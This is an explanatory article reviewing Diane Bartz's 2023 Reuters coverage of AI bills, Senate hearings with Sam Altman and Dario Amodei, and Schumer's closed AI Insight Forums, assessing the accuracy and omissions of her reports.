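# Diane Bartz's Reuters reporting on AI bills, hearings and forums in the US Congress

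## Who is Diane Bartz, and what did she report about AI in Congress?

Diane Bartz is a journalist who covered antitrust law for Reuters in Washington from 2007. In 2023 she also reported on the first attempts in the US Congress to regulate artificial intelligence after OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT drew public attention to the technology. She has a byline on at least six Reuters reports about AI policy from between May and July of that year. Two cover Senate hearings and one covers a pair of bills. The rest cover a speech by Microsoft's president, promises that AI companies made to the White House, and the range of rules that lawmakers were considering.

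### Career

The fullest account of her career is a short notice in Talking Biz News, a business journalism site, announcing her departure from Reuters. She worked at Agence France-Presse, the French news agency, from 1991 to 1999, writing and editing English copy on US issues and translating stories on Latin America and Canada from Spanish and French. She joined Reuters in 1999 and edited articles from the Americas for its general news clients until she began covering antitrust in 2007. Her foreign reporting included the war in Bosnia, elections in Mexico, El Salvador and Nicaragua, and a hostage-taking by rebels in Peru.

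Bartz was covering large technology companies through her antitrust reporting well before ChatGPT. Insurance Journal, a trade magazine that reprints Reuters stories, listed ten of hers from June 2022 to January 2023, six of them about Google or Meta, the owner of Facebook. In October 2021, after the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen testified to Congress, Bartz and Elizabeth Culliford wrote an article, also carried by Insurance Journal, on whether social media needed its own regulator. The idea of a dedicated regulator came up again in 2023, for AI.

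The notice of her departure is undated, so it is unclear exactly which events she could have covered. Talking Biz News numbers its posts, and this one's number falls between those of two posts by Chris Roush: *Antitrust reporter Papscun departing Bloomberg Law* (25 October 2023) and *Cantrill departing Bloomberg after five years* (21 March 2024). If the numbers follow the order of posting, the notice appeared between those dates. In that case, Bartz was still at Reuters for the Senate hearings of May and July 2023 and for the start of the AI Insight Forums that September. The forums were nine closed meetings on AI that the Senate Majority Leader, the Democrat Chuck Schumer, convened between September and December. She may or may not have been there for the last forums and for the debate over sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images of a person, made or altered with AI) in early 2024. Whatever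 Congress did from the summer of 2024 onward almost certainly came after she left.

### Congress in spring 2023

Members of Congress were filing AI bills quickly in the months when Bartz began to write about them. By June 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), they had introduced at least 40 bills that dealt with AI in whole or in part since the new Congress opened in January, and none had become law. Members of the previous Congress introduced at least 75 such bills over two years, six of which became law, so the monthly pace of introductions had more than doubled. The lack of new laws by June is not very informative, because less than six months of the two-year term had passed and Congress often enacts AI measures late, as parts of larger acts. The three earlier AI laws that the Congressional Research Service named as examples all passed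 this way. They set up research programs and set out how federal agencies should handle AI, but largely left private developers alone.

Many of the new bills had similarly modest aims. In mid-May Axios (2023) listed, among others, a proposal by the Democratic senator Michael Bennet for a task force to advise Congress on responsible AI use, and a bill to bar federal funding for automated nuclear launches without meaningful human control. Schumer, by contrast, wanted comprehensive legislation. He met three other senators that week to plan it and told the Senate that Congress "has to move fast". Bloomberg Government's *AI Threats Confront Eager Congress Grappling With Learning Curve* described the talks as still a long way from any sweeping law.

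News coverage can easily blur the difference between an announcement and a law, because senators hold press conferences at every stage. Some proposals begin as a framework, a published outline of what a law should contain, with no bill text and no legal force. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced one on 8 September 2023. They led the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. The framework called for requiring developers of certain AI systems to get a license from an independent oversight body. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of the year.

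A single member can introduce a bill without a vote. The same two senators had introduced one in June to remove Section 230 protection for claims about generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or sound. Section 230 shields online services from most lawsuits over content supplied by others. ProPublica's *S.1993* (2023) lists actions on only one day, 14 June, when Hawley introduced the bill and the Senate read it twice and sent it to the Commerce Committee. A committee may amend a bill and send it to the full chamber, or take no action, and most bills go no further than committee. Hawley later tried and failed to pass this one on the Senate floor, as his office reported in *Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable*.

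A bill has passed when one chamber approves it, but it is enacted only when both chambers approve the same text and the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto. Bills not enacted by the end of a two-year Congress lapse, and sponsors who want to keep pursuing them must reintroduce them. Bills that senators introduced in 2023 had until the start of January 2025.

### How a wire report works

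A wire report is a story that a news agency sells to other outlets, which may print it whole, shorten it or give it a new headline. The first sentence has to state the news by itself. The rest is ordered roughly from most to least important, so an editor short of space can cut from the bottom.

Bartz's report of 8 June 2023 on two new AI bills is typical. She first reported that senators had introduced the bills, then described each in one clause and named the sponsors. She quoted Mike Braun, a Republican backer of one bill, and Bennet, a Democratic backer of the other. She ended with three AI briefings that Schumer had scheduled for senators. Her first sentence contains "on Thursday" twice, and newspapers in Fiji and Pakistan both printed the slip uncorrected, which suggests that clients edit agency copy lightly.

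The range of sources in Bartz's reports varied with the occasion. For an analysis on 15 May, she and Jeffrey Dastin interviewed a senator, congressional staff, AI companies and interest groups. Ten days later she covered a speech by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, in a report that the Philippine site Interaksyon reprinted as *Microsoft chief says deep fakes are biggest AI concern* (2023). She quoted Smith at length but only a phrase from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. She noted that Microsoft backed OpenAI but included no critic of either company. The report reliably records what Microsoft wanted but does not assess the merits of its proposals.

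Reuters also revises stories during the day. The analysis of 15 May first ran as *Washington is determined to govern AI, but how?* (2023). The financial site Investing.com posted it at 6:05 a.m., and by 4:21 p.m. the headline there was *AI in Washington's crosshairs but consensus far from certain* (2023). The new headline emphasized disagreement more than determination, but the reporters had changed the text only by adding a sentence about Altman's appearance before a Senate panel the next day.

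Reuters revised its report on the next day's hearing in the same way. The trading site XM has a copy, *OpenAI chief concerned about AI being used to compromise elections*, by Bartz, Zeba Siddiqui and Dastin, with Reuters' note to clients that it had added quotations from Senator Mazie Hirono. The web address of the version in the Malaysian newspaper *The Star* contains an earlier headline, about licences instead of elections. The address of *The Star*'s copy of the Smith speech report also contains an earlier headline, about human control of AI. Each time, the editors had several newsworthy points to choose from and changed their minds about which to put in the headline.

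The most extensive changes were to a 21 July story on promises that AI companies had made to the White House. The Indian site ThePrint automatically republished a morning version from the Reuters feed, *OpenAI, Google, others pledge to watermark AI content for safety*, by Bartz and Hu. It attributed the news to "the Biden administration" and quoted nobody on the promises themselves. A later version in *The Star* quotes President Joe Biden near the top. The complete later text survives in an anonymous blog's repost, and its opening matches *The Star*'s. It credits three more reporters and adds a paragraph stating that the United States lagged behind the European Union in regulating AI.

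Some outlets changed Reuters stories when they reprinted them. The 8 June story covered two bills that six senators had introduced and that neither chamber had agreed to consider. Pakistan's *Express Tribune* ran it as *US Congress to consider two new bills on AI* (2023), with a line under the headline saying that Congress itself had introduced them. Insurance Journal's *Washington Is Determined to Govern AI, but How?* (2023) omits the reporters' names and the paragraph in which Bartz and Dastin described their interviews, so its readers could not tell who had reported the story or what it was based on. The worst case concerns a hearing on 25 July at which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, spoke about biological weapons. Reuters gave its story a sober headline, *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023). The Turkish broadcaster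 TRT World ran it as *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023), added to the headline that the risk "could cause human extinction", and called Amodei a senator in the summary, although the agency text below gave his job correctly.

### The reports under her name

In order of date, the AI reports from 2023 that carry Bartz's byline are these:

- 15 May, with Jeffrey Dastin: an analysis of the ways in which Congress might regulate AI.
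- 16 May, with Zeba Siddiqui and Jeffrey Dastin: Altman's first appearance before Congress, at a Senate hearing.
- 25 May, alone: Smith's speech in Washington on deepfakes and on how the government should regulate AI.
- 8 June, with additional reporting by David Shepardson: one Senate bill to make agencies tell people when they are dealing with AI, and another to set up an office to track American competitiveness in technology.
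- 21 July, with Krystal Hu: voluntary safety commitments by seven AI companies.
- 25 July: the Senate hearing on AI and biological weapons.

Two of these reports cover proposals that lawmakers were hearing from the industry and the White House while they decided what to do. According to Interaksyon's copy of the report on his 25 May speech, Smith called for a licensing system for the most critical forms of AI and for new export controls to stop people from stealing powerful models or using them in breach of the rules. He wanted developers to track how customers used their models, much as banks do with "Know Your Customer" checks. He also said that AI running the electric grid or water supply should have safety brakes to keep humans in charge, and that people should be able to tell real photographs and videos from generated ones. For context, Bartz reported that Congress had "struggled" for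 weeks over which laws to pass.

Labels for AI content came up again on 21 July, when OpenAI, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and a smaller firm, Inflection, told the White House that they would develop a way to watermark AI-generated text, images, audio and video. They also promised to test systems thoroughly before release and to share information on how to reduce risks. Bartz and Hu noted that it was unclear how the watermark would show once people passed the content on. They were less careful in writing that the deal "is seen as a win" for Biden's effort to regulate AI, since they named nobody who saw it that way and the voluntary commitments created no legal duty. The report mentioned Congress only briefly, citing Biden's wish for bipartisan legislation and a bill to make political advertisers disclose their use of AI.

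The list is probably incomplete, because reprints easily lose their bylines. Nor should it include every Reuters story on AI in Congress from those months, since several of the agency's reporters covered the subject. *Bipartisan U.S. bill would end Section 230 immunity for generative AI* (2023) is by Katie Paul, who had shared a byline with Bartz on a Meta antitrust case the previous December. Shepardson, who helped with the 8 June story, had written with Bartz about Haugen's testimony in 2021 and the government's lawsuit over Google's advertising business in January 2023. No report by Bartz on the Blumenthal-Hawley framework has been found, though she was very probably still at Reuters when the senators announced it. Given her dates at the agency, she could also have covered the September 2023 bill against deepfakes in elections and the first of Schumer's forums, but only a copy with her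 byline would confirm it.

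## How did the reporting judge the chances of an AI law?

On 15 May 2023 Diane Bartz and Jeffrey Dastin reported that lawmakers wanted guardrails for AI but that agreement on them was "far from certain". They didn't give odds or a date for a law. They mostly described the options under discussion and gave some reasons why Congress might not agree on any of them.

The local news site Lincoln Daily News has the complete text, with the byline that Insurance Journal dropped. The reporters quoted Senator Michael Bennet and four people from AI companies or business groups by name. Their other sources were unnamed congressional aides and an unnamed person following the discussions. They quoted no consumer or civil rights group, so readers learned more about what businesses wanted than about what their likely critics wanted.

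### The options in spring 2023

IBM and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a large business lobby, favored rules only for critical uses of AI. Bartz and Dastin explained that under this "risk-based" approach, the Food and Drug Administration would scrutinize AI that diagnoses cancer, while AI for entertainment would be unregulated. Jordan Crenshaw of the Chamber told them that a video recommendation may carry less risk than a decision about someone's health or finances. The European Union was moving toward similar rules.

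The Chamber could support regulation in principle without supporting any bill. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Artificial Intelligence Commission 2023* (2023), a commission set up by the lobby advised lawmakers to look first at existing laws and write new ones only to fill gaps. How strict the new rules should be would depend on the risk. Crenshaw took the same position in Politico's *'It's got everyone's attention'* in early May, saying that Congress should "do an inventory" of possible gaps and hold off on detailed rules. If the FDA already had enough power over cancer software, Congress would not need to act.

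Bennet thought a focus on risk was not enough and wanted a "values-based approach" that prioritized privacy, civil liberties and rights. One of his aides said risk-based rules could miss AI that recommends videos promoting white supremacy. Crenshaw had used video recommendation as an example of low risk, so the two sides disagreed about what counts as a serious harm, which more technical knowledge would not have settled. Legislators were also discussing how to stop AI from discriminating by race, perhaps in mortgage decisions, but the only source for this was the unnamed person following the talks.

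Bennet's own bill would not have regulated video recommendations either, because it would have given private companies no new duties. Bartz had covered it alone on 28 April, in *U.S. senator introduces bill targeting AI's shortfalls* (2023). She wrote that a task force would spend 18 months looking for shortfalls in the oversight of AI, recommend reforms if needed and then shut down. *Bennet Introduces Legislation to Stand Up An AI Task Force* (2023), from the Office of Senator Michael Bennet, described a narrower job, reviewing the federal government's own AI policies and uses.

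Lawmakers also had to decide whether to regulate the developer of an AI system or the company that uses it to deal with consumers. If a hospital buys a system that misses a tumor, for example, a law could put duties on the developer, which built and tested the system, or on the hospital, which chose to rely on it. The choice matters most for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, because their developers cannot foresee every use. Bartz and Dastin mentioned this debate in one sentence and named nobody on either side.

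According to Bartz and Dastin, Schumer's plan "requires" independent experts to test AI before its release. Senate Democrats' *Schumer Launches Major Effort To Get Ahead Of Artificial Intelligence*, his own announcement, describes a slightly weaker rule, under which companies would have to allow experts to review and test their technology before a release or update, and give users the results. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2023) pointed out that the rule might cover all AI or only the riskier applications. Experts could test both the cancer software and the video recommender if it covered all AI, but a rule limited to risky uses would have put Schumer fairly close to IBM and the Chamber.

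Schumer had also not yet drafted a bill, as Insurance Journal's *Senate Leader Calls for AI Rules as ChatGPT Surges in Popularity* (2023) reported in April. Bartz and Dastin left this out, which made his plan look further along than it was. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, told Politico that the plan was "incredibly vague right now".

The most far-reaching proposal came from Cullen O'Keefe, a research scientist at OpenAI. In an April talk at Stanford, O'Keefe suggested creating an agency, the Office for AI Safety and Infrastructure Security (OASIS), that would require companies to get a license before training powerful AI models or operating the data centers needed to train them. The requirement would depend more on a model's power than on its use. A small program that only reads scans would probably not need a license, but a very powerful general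 model would, even if its owner planned to use it only to recommend videos.

It is unclear how much support the idea had inside OpenAI then. The talk in question was probably a lunch event with O'Keefe that Stanford Law School advertised and its effective altruism group organized. Bartz and Dastin were careful to attribute the thinking to OpenAI "staff". The company's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, told them that a trustworthy body could "hold developers accountable", but that agreeing on standards and risks mattered more than the mechanics.

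The reporters were right to give O'Keefe's talk so much space. The next day Altman endorsed licensing before a Senate panel, and the idea met immediate opposition. ITIF's *Washington Confronts a New AI Fight* quotes a technology lobbyist who called the licensing agency "baffling" and Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, who called it "seriously flawed".

### The obstacles

Bartz and Dastin named four obstacles: a polarized Congress, the 2024 presidential election, other urgent business such as raising the debt ceiling, and Republicans who might "balk at any AI regulation".

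The debt ceiling mattered least. Congress dealt with it in early June 2023 and passed no broad AI law in the remaining 19 months of its term. The election's effect is harder to assess. It took up time and attention, and unfinished bills lapsed soon afterward. But in June 2025, months after the election, the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still found no federal law that gave the government broad authority over the development or use of AI.

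Polarization became a better explanation over time. In July 2023 the Los Angeles Times article *Congress wants to regulate AI. Big Tech is eager to help* reported that the AI debate did not yet look particularly partisan, partly because most people had no settled view. Analysts were unsure whether polarization would slow it down. The parties were mostly fighting about other things that year, and several of the main AI proposals had sponsors from both. In 2026 the news site NOTUS tried to document how every member of Congress felt about AI and found a striking partisan split.

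Many Republicans did resist AI regulation, but saying they resisted "any AI regulation" was too strong. The only evidence given was one unnamed Senate aide's warning against "government micromanagement of computer code", which objects to a certain kind of rule and does not reject all regulation. Senator Ted Cruz would have been a stronger example a month later, when he told a technology conference that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing in this area", according to Gulf News. But Josh Hawley, also a Republican, was working on AI rules with a Democrat, and none of the Republicans the NOTUS reporter spoke to in 2026 opposed all regulation.

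The analysis mentions two more obstacles without calling them that. Adam Kovacevich, head of the pro-technology group Chamber of Progress, said that the big companies' main priority was to push against "premature overreaction". Bartz and Dastin noted that the last major new regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, was created after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. *The U.S. Regulates Cars, Radio and TV. When Will It Regulate A.I.?* (Philbrick, 2023) gave an older example of Congress acting after a disaster. In 1937 an untested liquid medicine killed more than 100 people, and Congress strengthened the FDA's powers the following year. On this view, the chances of a strong AI law depended less on the quality of the proposals than on whether something went badly wrong.

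### Two headlines for one article

The first Reuters headline, *Washington Is Determined to Govern AI, but How?*, implied that the government had decided to act and only had to pick a method. The later headline, with "consensus far from certain", fits the article better because the opening sentence included that doubt from the start.

Common Dreams' *Mainstream Media Gives Congress an Unearned Redemption Arc on AI* (2023) criticized similar headlines in *Wired* and *The New Yorker*. It argued that describing lawmakers as wanting to regulate but not knowing how makes a political choice look like a lack of expertise, and that many members owned shares in the companies concerned. The article does not mention Reuters, but the first Reuters headline is open to the same criticism. The story under that headline is less open to it because Bartz and Dastin reported that companies and some Republicans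 might resist, though they did not mention members' shareholdings.

### Other forecasts from 2023

Most people who wrote about the subject that year were cautious, and some were more specific than Reuters. Politico ended its early May article with Kaushik saying, "I would not hold my hopes high for this Congress." Kaushik also saw a hopeful precedent in the CHIPS and Science Act, a large law on microchips and research. Schumer first floated it as a very loose idea in 2019, and it became law in 2022. At that speed, a law based on Schumer's AI plan would have passed in 2026, after the Congress Bartz and Dastin were writing about had ended.

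On the same day as the Reuters analysis, Michigan Public's *Congress wants to regulate AI* (2023), an NPR story, reported that Congress had missed its chances to set rules for the internet and social media. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor, thought quicker action by the White House might be the best option. President Joe Biden did issue an executive order on AI at the end of October. In the Reuters analysis, Bartz and Dastin mentioned the White House only in connection with its meeting with company chiefs.

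Four days later Bloomberg Government reported that Dick Durbin, one of the most senior Democrats in the Senate, doubted Congress would act. "It will be amazing if we do something, and we should," said Durbin, who thought Congress took too much time. Hawley said of the details of any guardrails, "Nobody knows, right?" Altman hoped Congress would act.

Expectations rose a little when Schumer set out a fuller plan in June. The law firm DLA Piper titled its client note *Momentum builds for comprehensive bipartisan legislation on artificial intelligence* (2023). But an Associated Press story in Fortune (2023) said it was "unclear if Schumer will be able to accomplish his goals" and described efforts in the House as more scattered. By late July, The New York Times' *In U.S., Regulating A.I. Is in Its 'Early Days'* (2023) said it was still too soon to predict even a rough sketch of the rules. It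 concluded that the hearings, speeches and voluntary promises of the previous months did not yet mean very much.

The most useful forecast came in October from another law firm. Covington's *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2023) called the future of a comprehensive law uncertain and saw no consensus on its substance or on how to write it. But members had introduced more than a dozen bipartisan bills on specific subjects, and Covington thought it likely that at least some targeted legislation could become law in the near future. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed a new AI agency, also gave narrow bills the better chance in its *Artificial Intelligence Legislative Outlook* (2023), which quoted the Democratic senator Mark Warner: "If we try to overreach, we may come up with goose eggs."

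The record up to mid-2025 supports this distinction. Congress had passed mainly targeted AI provisions, as the Congressional Research Service reported, and no broad law. Bartz and Dastin did not separate the two when they expressed doubt about consensus, so readers could not tell which kinds of bill had a chance. Covington had the advantage of writing five months later, and in that time committees had approved several bills on the government's own use of AI. Still, Politico had written in early May that Washington could regulate its own AI much faster than the industry's.

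### What the analysis missed

The Reuters analysis has little on how Congress works internally. Politico reported that Schumer had announced his plan before key committee leaders knew about it. He would need Maria Cantwell, chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, who had almost single-handedly blocked a bipartisan data privacy bill the year before. Software lobbyists thought a new version of that bill was the best way to pass AI rules, but nobody had reintroduced it. Lawmakers also disagreed about timing. Representative Ted Lieu wanted an expert commission to study the matter first, while Senator Martin Heinrich thought Congress already knew enough to act. These obstacles were more concrete than polarization and existed even among Democrats.

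The larger omission is pre-emption, a federal law's power to override state laws on the same matter. Bartz and Dastin did not mention the states. There were early signs of state action. A software lobbyist told Politico that states were "moving forward" while the federal government was absent. By the fall the R Street Institute had counted 191 AI-related bills in the states that year, and it warned that states and federal agencies would set policy if Congress did not. In *Regulating AI* (2023), published late that year, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and more than 60 state and local chambers opposed a "patchwork" of state rules. Disputes over pre-emption and liability had already divided lawmakers on privacy, and in *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) the R Street Institute expected the same disputes to make an AI law difficult.

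The two reporters' short wire story from May 2023 left out federal pre-emption of state AI laws. That is understandable, since few people were discussing it then, but it makes the story a poor guide to the later debate. The reporters described companies that wanted light rules and legislators who were considering heavier ones. Once states began to regulate, a federal law could also reduce the number of rules that companies faced, which gave industry a new reason to want one. The Senate rejected a ten-year block on most state AI rules in the summer of 2025, but pre-emption came back in later drafts. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September 2026 draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state laws.

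OpenAI's proposals show the change. In 2023 one of its researchers suggested a federal licensing agency. In June 2026, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, the company proposed writing recent state laws on advanced AI into federal law, strengthening a government center that evaluates models, and then pre-empting the states.

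## What did the reports say about the Senate hearings and closed forums?

Diane Bartz's two reports on Senate AI hearings in 2023 are mostly accurate, but both contain quotations that differ from the official transcripts. Both also quote company executives and leave out the academics who testified alongside them. That autumn, the Senate held its best-known AI discussions in closed meetings, and nobody can check the coverage of those against a public transcript because there isn't one.

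### Sam Altman's hearing, 16 May 2023

Altman appeared before the Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Blumenthal and Hawley led. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a longtime critic of current AI methods. Blumenthal began by playing a recording of words ChatGPT had written, read in a voice that software had cloned from his speeches.

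Bartz, Zeba Siddiqui and Jeffrey Dastin opened their Reuters report with Altman calling AI interference in elections a "significant area of concern" and saying he was nervous about it. The quotations are accurate, but the report does not explain what worried him. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), a rush transcript from the same day, shows that Altman was answering Hawley, who had brought up research in which language models predicted people's answers to opinion surveys. Hawley asked whether campaigns or foreign governments could use such predictions to influence voters. Altman replied that he was concerned more broadly about models that could manipulate people in one-on-one conversation. He expected people to adapt, as they had to photoshopped images, but thought the problem would be much bigger.

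The report's only example is a fake picture of Donald Trump's arrest, which Senator Mazie Hirono mentioned later. Readers probably came away thinking about fake images, but Altman had mostly talked about persuasion.

The story's earlier headline was about licences, which were arguably bigger news than elections. Elections were timely and easy to understand, but many people were already worried about them. It was much less usual for the head of a leading AI company to ask Congress to require companies like his to get permission for their products. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them".

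The report briefly covers licensing and the agency that an OpenAI researcher had proposed in April. It says Altman suggested that the US should "in general" consider licensing and testing for AI models. His opening statement limited this to models above a threshold of capabilities. When Hirono pointed out that Congress could require labels on fake images without a licensing scheme, Altman agreed that today's models did not need one. He wanted licensing for the far more powerful systems he expected later. The report leaves out this exchange, so readers could easily think he proposed licensing as his answer to election fakes.

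Senator Jon Ossoff asked Sam Altman where a law should draw the line. Altman said the easiest way would be to license any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. He said he would prefer a test based on what a model can do, which would be harder to write but more accurate, and would leave small companies and independent researchers under lighter rules. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, Altman said the ability to manipulate a person's behavior or beliefs would be a "good threshold" and the ability to help create new biological agents a "great threshold", according to the official transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*.

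Reuters applied the phrase "great threshold" to manipulation and left out biology. Later editing of the official record does not explain the difference, because Hendrix has the same wording as the record. The misquotation is minor, but the omission matters because biological risk was Altman's other example of what should trigger a license, and Bartz led her next hearing report with it ten weeks later.

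The passage on training data is also unreliable, because it makes Altman's position sound much clearer than it was. According to the report, he thought companies should be able to keep their data out of AI training, but material on the public web could be used. In the U.S. Senate transcript, he gives the right to refuse to users, not companies. About the public web, he said models could link to pages "even if we don't train on that" and people should have more ways to get their data taken down. He did not tell Ossoff whether OpenAI should be free to train on public material. Senator Marsha Blackburn had already asked him to promise not to use songwriters' copyrighted work without consent, and he had not answered her directly.

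The last sentence restates IBM's case for risk-based rules but does not mention that Montgomery and Altman disagreed about a new agency. Senator Lindsey Graham asked each witness whether such an agency should license AI tools. Altman said he would be "enthusiastic about that", while Montgomery preferred to build on existing regulators and, when Graham pressed her, said "I don't think so". She later softened this, telling Senator Cory Booker that she could imagine a need for a specialized agency. Both companies said they wanted regulation, but they still disagreed on a question Congress would have to decide.

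The fullest surviving copy of the report does not mention Marcus, though it quotes Booker saying, in a question to him, that there was no way to put the genie back in the bottle. Marcus wanted a cabinet-level body for AI and a safety review before any company released a system to roughly 100 million people. He supported licensing, but warned that badly designed rules could shut out small companies while changing little else. He was the only witness to attack the industry directly, saying that its preferred plan "boils down to trust us".

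Thirteen senators asked questions, and the report is only a little over 400 words, so the reporters had to cut nearly everything. They reasonably left out the discussion of jobs, and even Hawley's suggestion that Congress simply let people sue AI companies, although he and Blumenthal introduced a bill along those lines in June. Omitting Marcus is harder to defend, because he was the only witness who did not represent a company and the reporters had space for Altman's thoughts on advertising.

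### Dario Amodei's hearing, 25 July 2023

The same subcommittee heard from Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in July. He appeared with Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a pioneer of modern AI, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley.

Bartz's Reuters report begins with senators of both parties alarmed about malicious uses of AI, "focusing on" a possible biological attack. Amodei did focus on that, but the senators' own worries were more varied. In the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Blumenthal mentioned dangerous viruses in his opening statement, but his first question to the witnesses was about elections. Hawley's nightmare was a world in which a few corporations controlled AI, and he began by questioning Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic. Amy Klobuchar was most interested in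 fake political advertisements. Hawley is the only Republican in the report, and his quotation is about making sure the technology is good for Americans, not about biology.

Even so, it made sense to lead with biology. Amodei had asked the senators to concentrate on it, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) also led with his warning about weapons. The warning was new to most readers, and his company had spent six months studying the risk with biosecurity experts.

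Bartz also included the important qualification that AI could not yet help to build a biological weapon, which was slightly stronger than what Amodei said. He told the senators that existing tools could already fill in some of the difficult steps, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". Bartz quoted him on filling in the steps but left out those last words, and the qualification in her next paragraph seems to contradict the quotation.

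The more serious omission is the time frame. The report calls the danger a "medium-term" risk, which a reader could easily take to mean ten years or more. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, defined medium-term risks as those "we will face in two to three years". He expected a substantial risk that AI could supply all the missing steps by then without suitable safeguards. He gave the same time frame in his spoken testimony. Bartz joined the end of this forecast to his next sentence, about a "grave threat" to national security, so the quotation seems to describe the present.

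She could have fixed this with three or four words. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* reported that Amodei feared the danger could arrive "in as little as two years". In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices with biological weapons.

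Bartz's quotations from Blumenthal also differ from the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript. She quotes him as saying that the experts building AI "are warning of human extinction" and that he wanted to "use this hearing to write laws". In the transcript, his opening statement mentions extinction, but not in that sentence, and he says he wants to write "real laws, enforceable laws". Bartz probably quoted a prepared text that he departed from. The extra words matter because a few minutes earlier he had called the AI companies' promises to the White House "unspecific and unenforceable". Bartz mentions those promises as a step toward safer technology but does not include his criticism.

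None of the witnesses' policy proposals are in the report, although the hearing's subtitle was "Principles for Regulation". Amodei wanted three things:

- tighter security for the AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to the models on companies' servers
- safety tests that new models would have to pass before release
- government funding for research on how to test AI, since the methods were still immature

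He accepted in writing that strict tests might slow AI development substantially, and that this "may be a necessary outcome". It was unusual for the head of an AI company to tell Congress this, and it would have made a good alternative lead.

The story doesn't mention Bengio or Russell. Bengio had once expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, but now thought it could arrive within a few years or decades. He called for licenses and for an end to releasing large trained models that anyone could cheaply adapt for disinformation. Russell wanted a legal right to know whether one is dealing with a person or a machine, and a duty to recall systems that break the rules. Both supported regulation, and neither had an AI company's products to sell. With only Amodei in the story, a skeptical reader could have taken the warning for a company's sales pitch.

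The report is just over 300 words long, so it could not have covered all of this. But one sentence noting that two independent scientists had also called for strict rules would have been more useful than the closing paragraph on how generative AI had made headlines.

### The AI Insight Forums

Schumer announced the AI Insight Forums in June 2023 because he wanted a different way for senators to learn about AI. He hosted all nine with Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds and Todd Young, both Republicans. More than 150 experts took part. The first forum was general, and the others covered subjects such as jobs, elections, copyright, privacy and national security.

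More than 60 senators came to the first closed forum, Axios reported. The guests included Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg. The senators listened but could not question the executives directly, and the hosts did not allow the press in.

It is not certain who covered the forums for Reuters. Shepardson and Cowan (2023) wrote its June report on Schumer's AI plan. MalaysiaNow's copy of a July Reuters story, *Alarmed by AI's potential, US Senate to summon experts*, has no byline. No known report on the forums has Bartz's byline. David Shepardson is more likely than Bartz to have covered them, given his earlier stories, but that is only a guess.

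The July story described the planned forums poorly. Published two days after Amodei's testimony about biological weapons, it said senators alarmed by AI would summon experts to "hearings". Schumer had promised the forums a month before that testimony, and he did not intend them to be hearings.

VentureBeat's *Senate will get crash course in AI this fall, says Schumer* reported Schumer's argument that an ordinary hearing, built around senators' questions, would not work for a subject this complicated. He wanted experts with different interests to argue with one another. The transcript of Altman's hearing offers some support for this. When Blumenthal asked Altman about his biggest nightmare, Altman talked about jobs. Marcus, unsure whether the rules allowed him to intervene, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman then said that the industry could "cause significant harm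 to the world". That exchange, one of the most revealing of the day, happened because one witness challenged another.

It also happened in public, which is why the objections to the closed doors were stronger than Schumer's defense of them. Hawley called the first forum "the biggest gathering of monopolists since the Gilded Age" and said it should have been a real, public hearing. *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy* (Confino, 2023) also quoted Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, who did not understand why the press had to stay outside. Schumer answered that senators needed expert help with a highly technical subject, and he compared the forums to the preparation of the CHIPS and Science Act. That justifies inviting experts but does little to justify keeping reporters out. He told reporters that later forums might be open.

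Reporters had to rely on what people told them after the closed forums. Outside the first one, Schumer said he had asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI and everyone had raised their hands, though this was an easy question to agree on. Confino noted that the executives' recommendations largely matched their companies' interests, with Zuckerberg, for example, praising open-source AI shortly after Meta had made its own model free to the public.

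Axios also had a copy of Zuckerberg's prepared remarks, and after the eighth forum Senator Chuck Schumer's office published participants' statements in *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. Reporters could find out who had attended and what they had planned to say, but not which arguments changed anyone's mind or which questions an executive had avoided. There was no transcript of the September forum that could have shown whether a journalist had misquoted Altman, as Reuters did in May.

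Miller (2023) interviewed participants for the site Tech Policy Press, and the resulting *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* is the best account of the later forums. At the eighth forum, on catastrophic risks, Schumer gave each of 17 guests thirty seconds to state their "p(doom)", the probability they put on advanced AI ending in disaster. The guests included Bengio and Russell, so senators heard again from the two scientists whom Bartz had left out in July. Russell refused to give a number, arguing that the outcome depended on what people decided to do. He said afterward that the guests who answered zero were almost exactly those with money at stake. This is a serious charge, but nobody outside the room can check it without a record of the answers.

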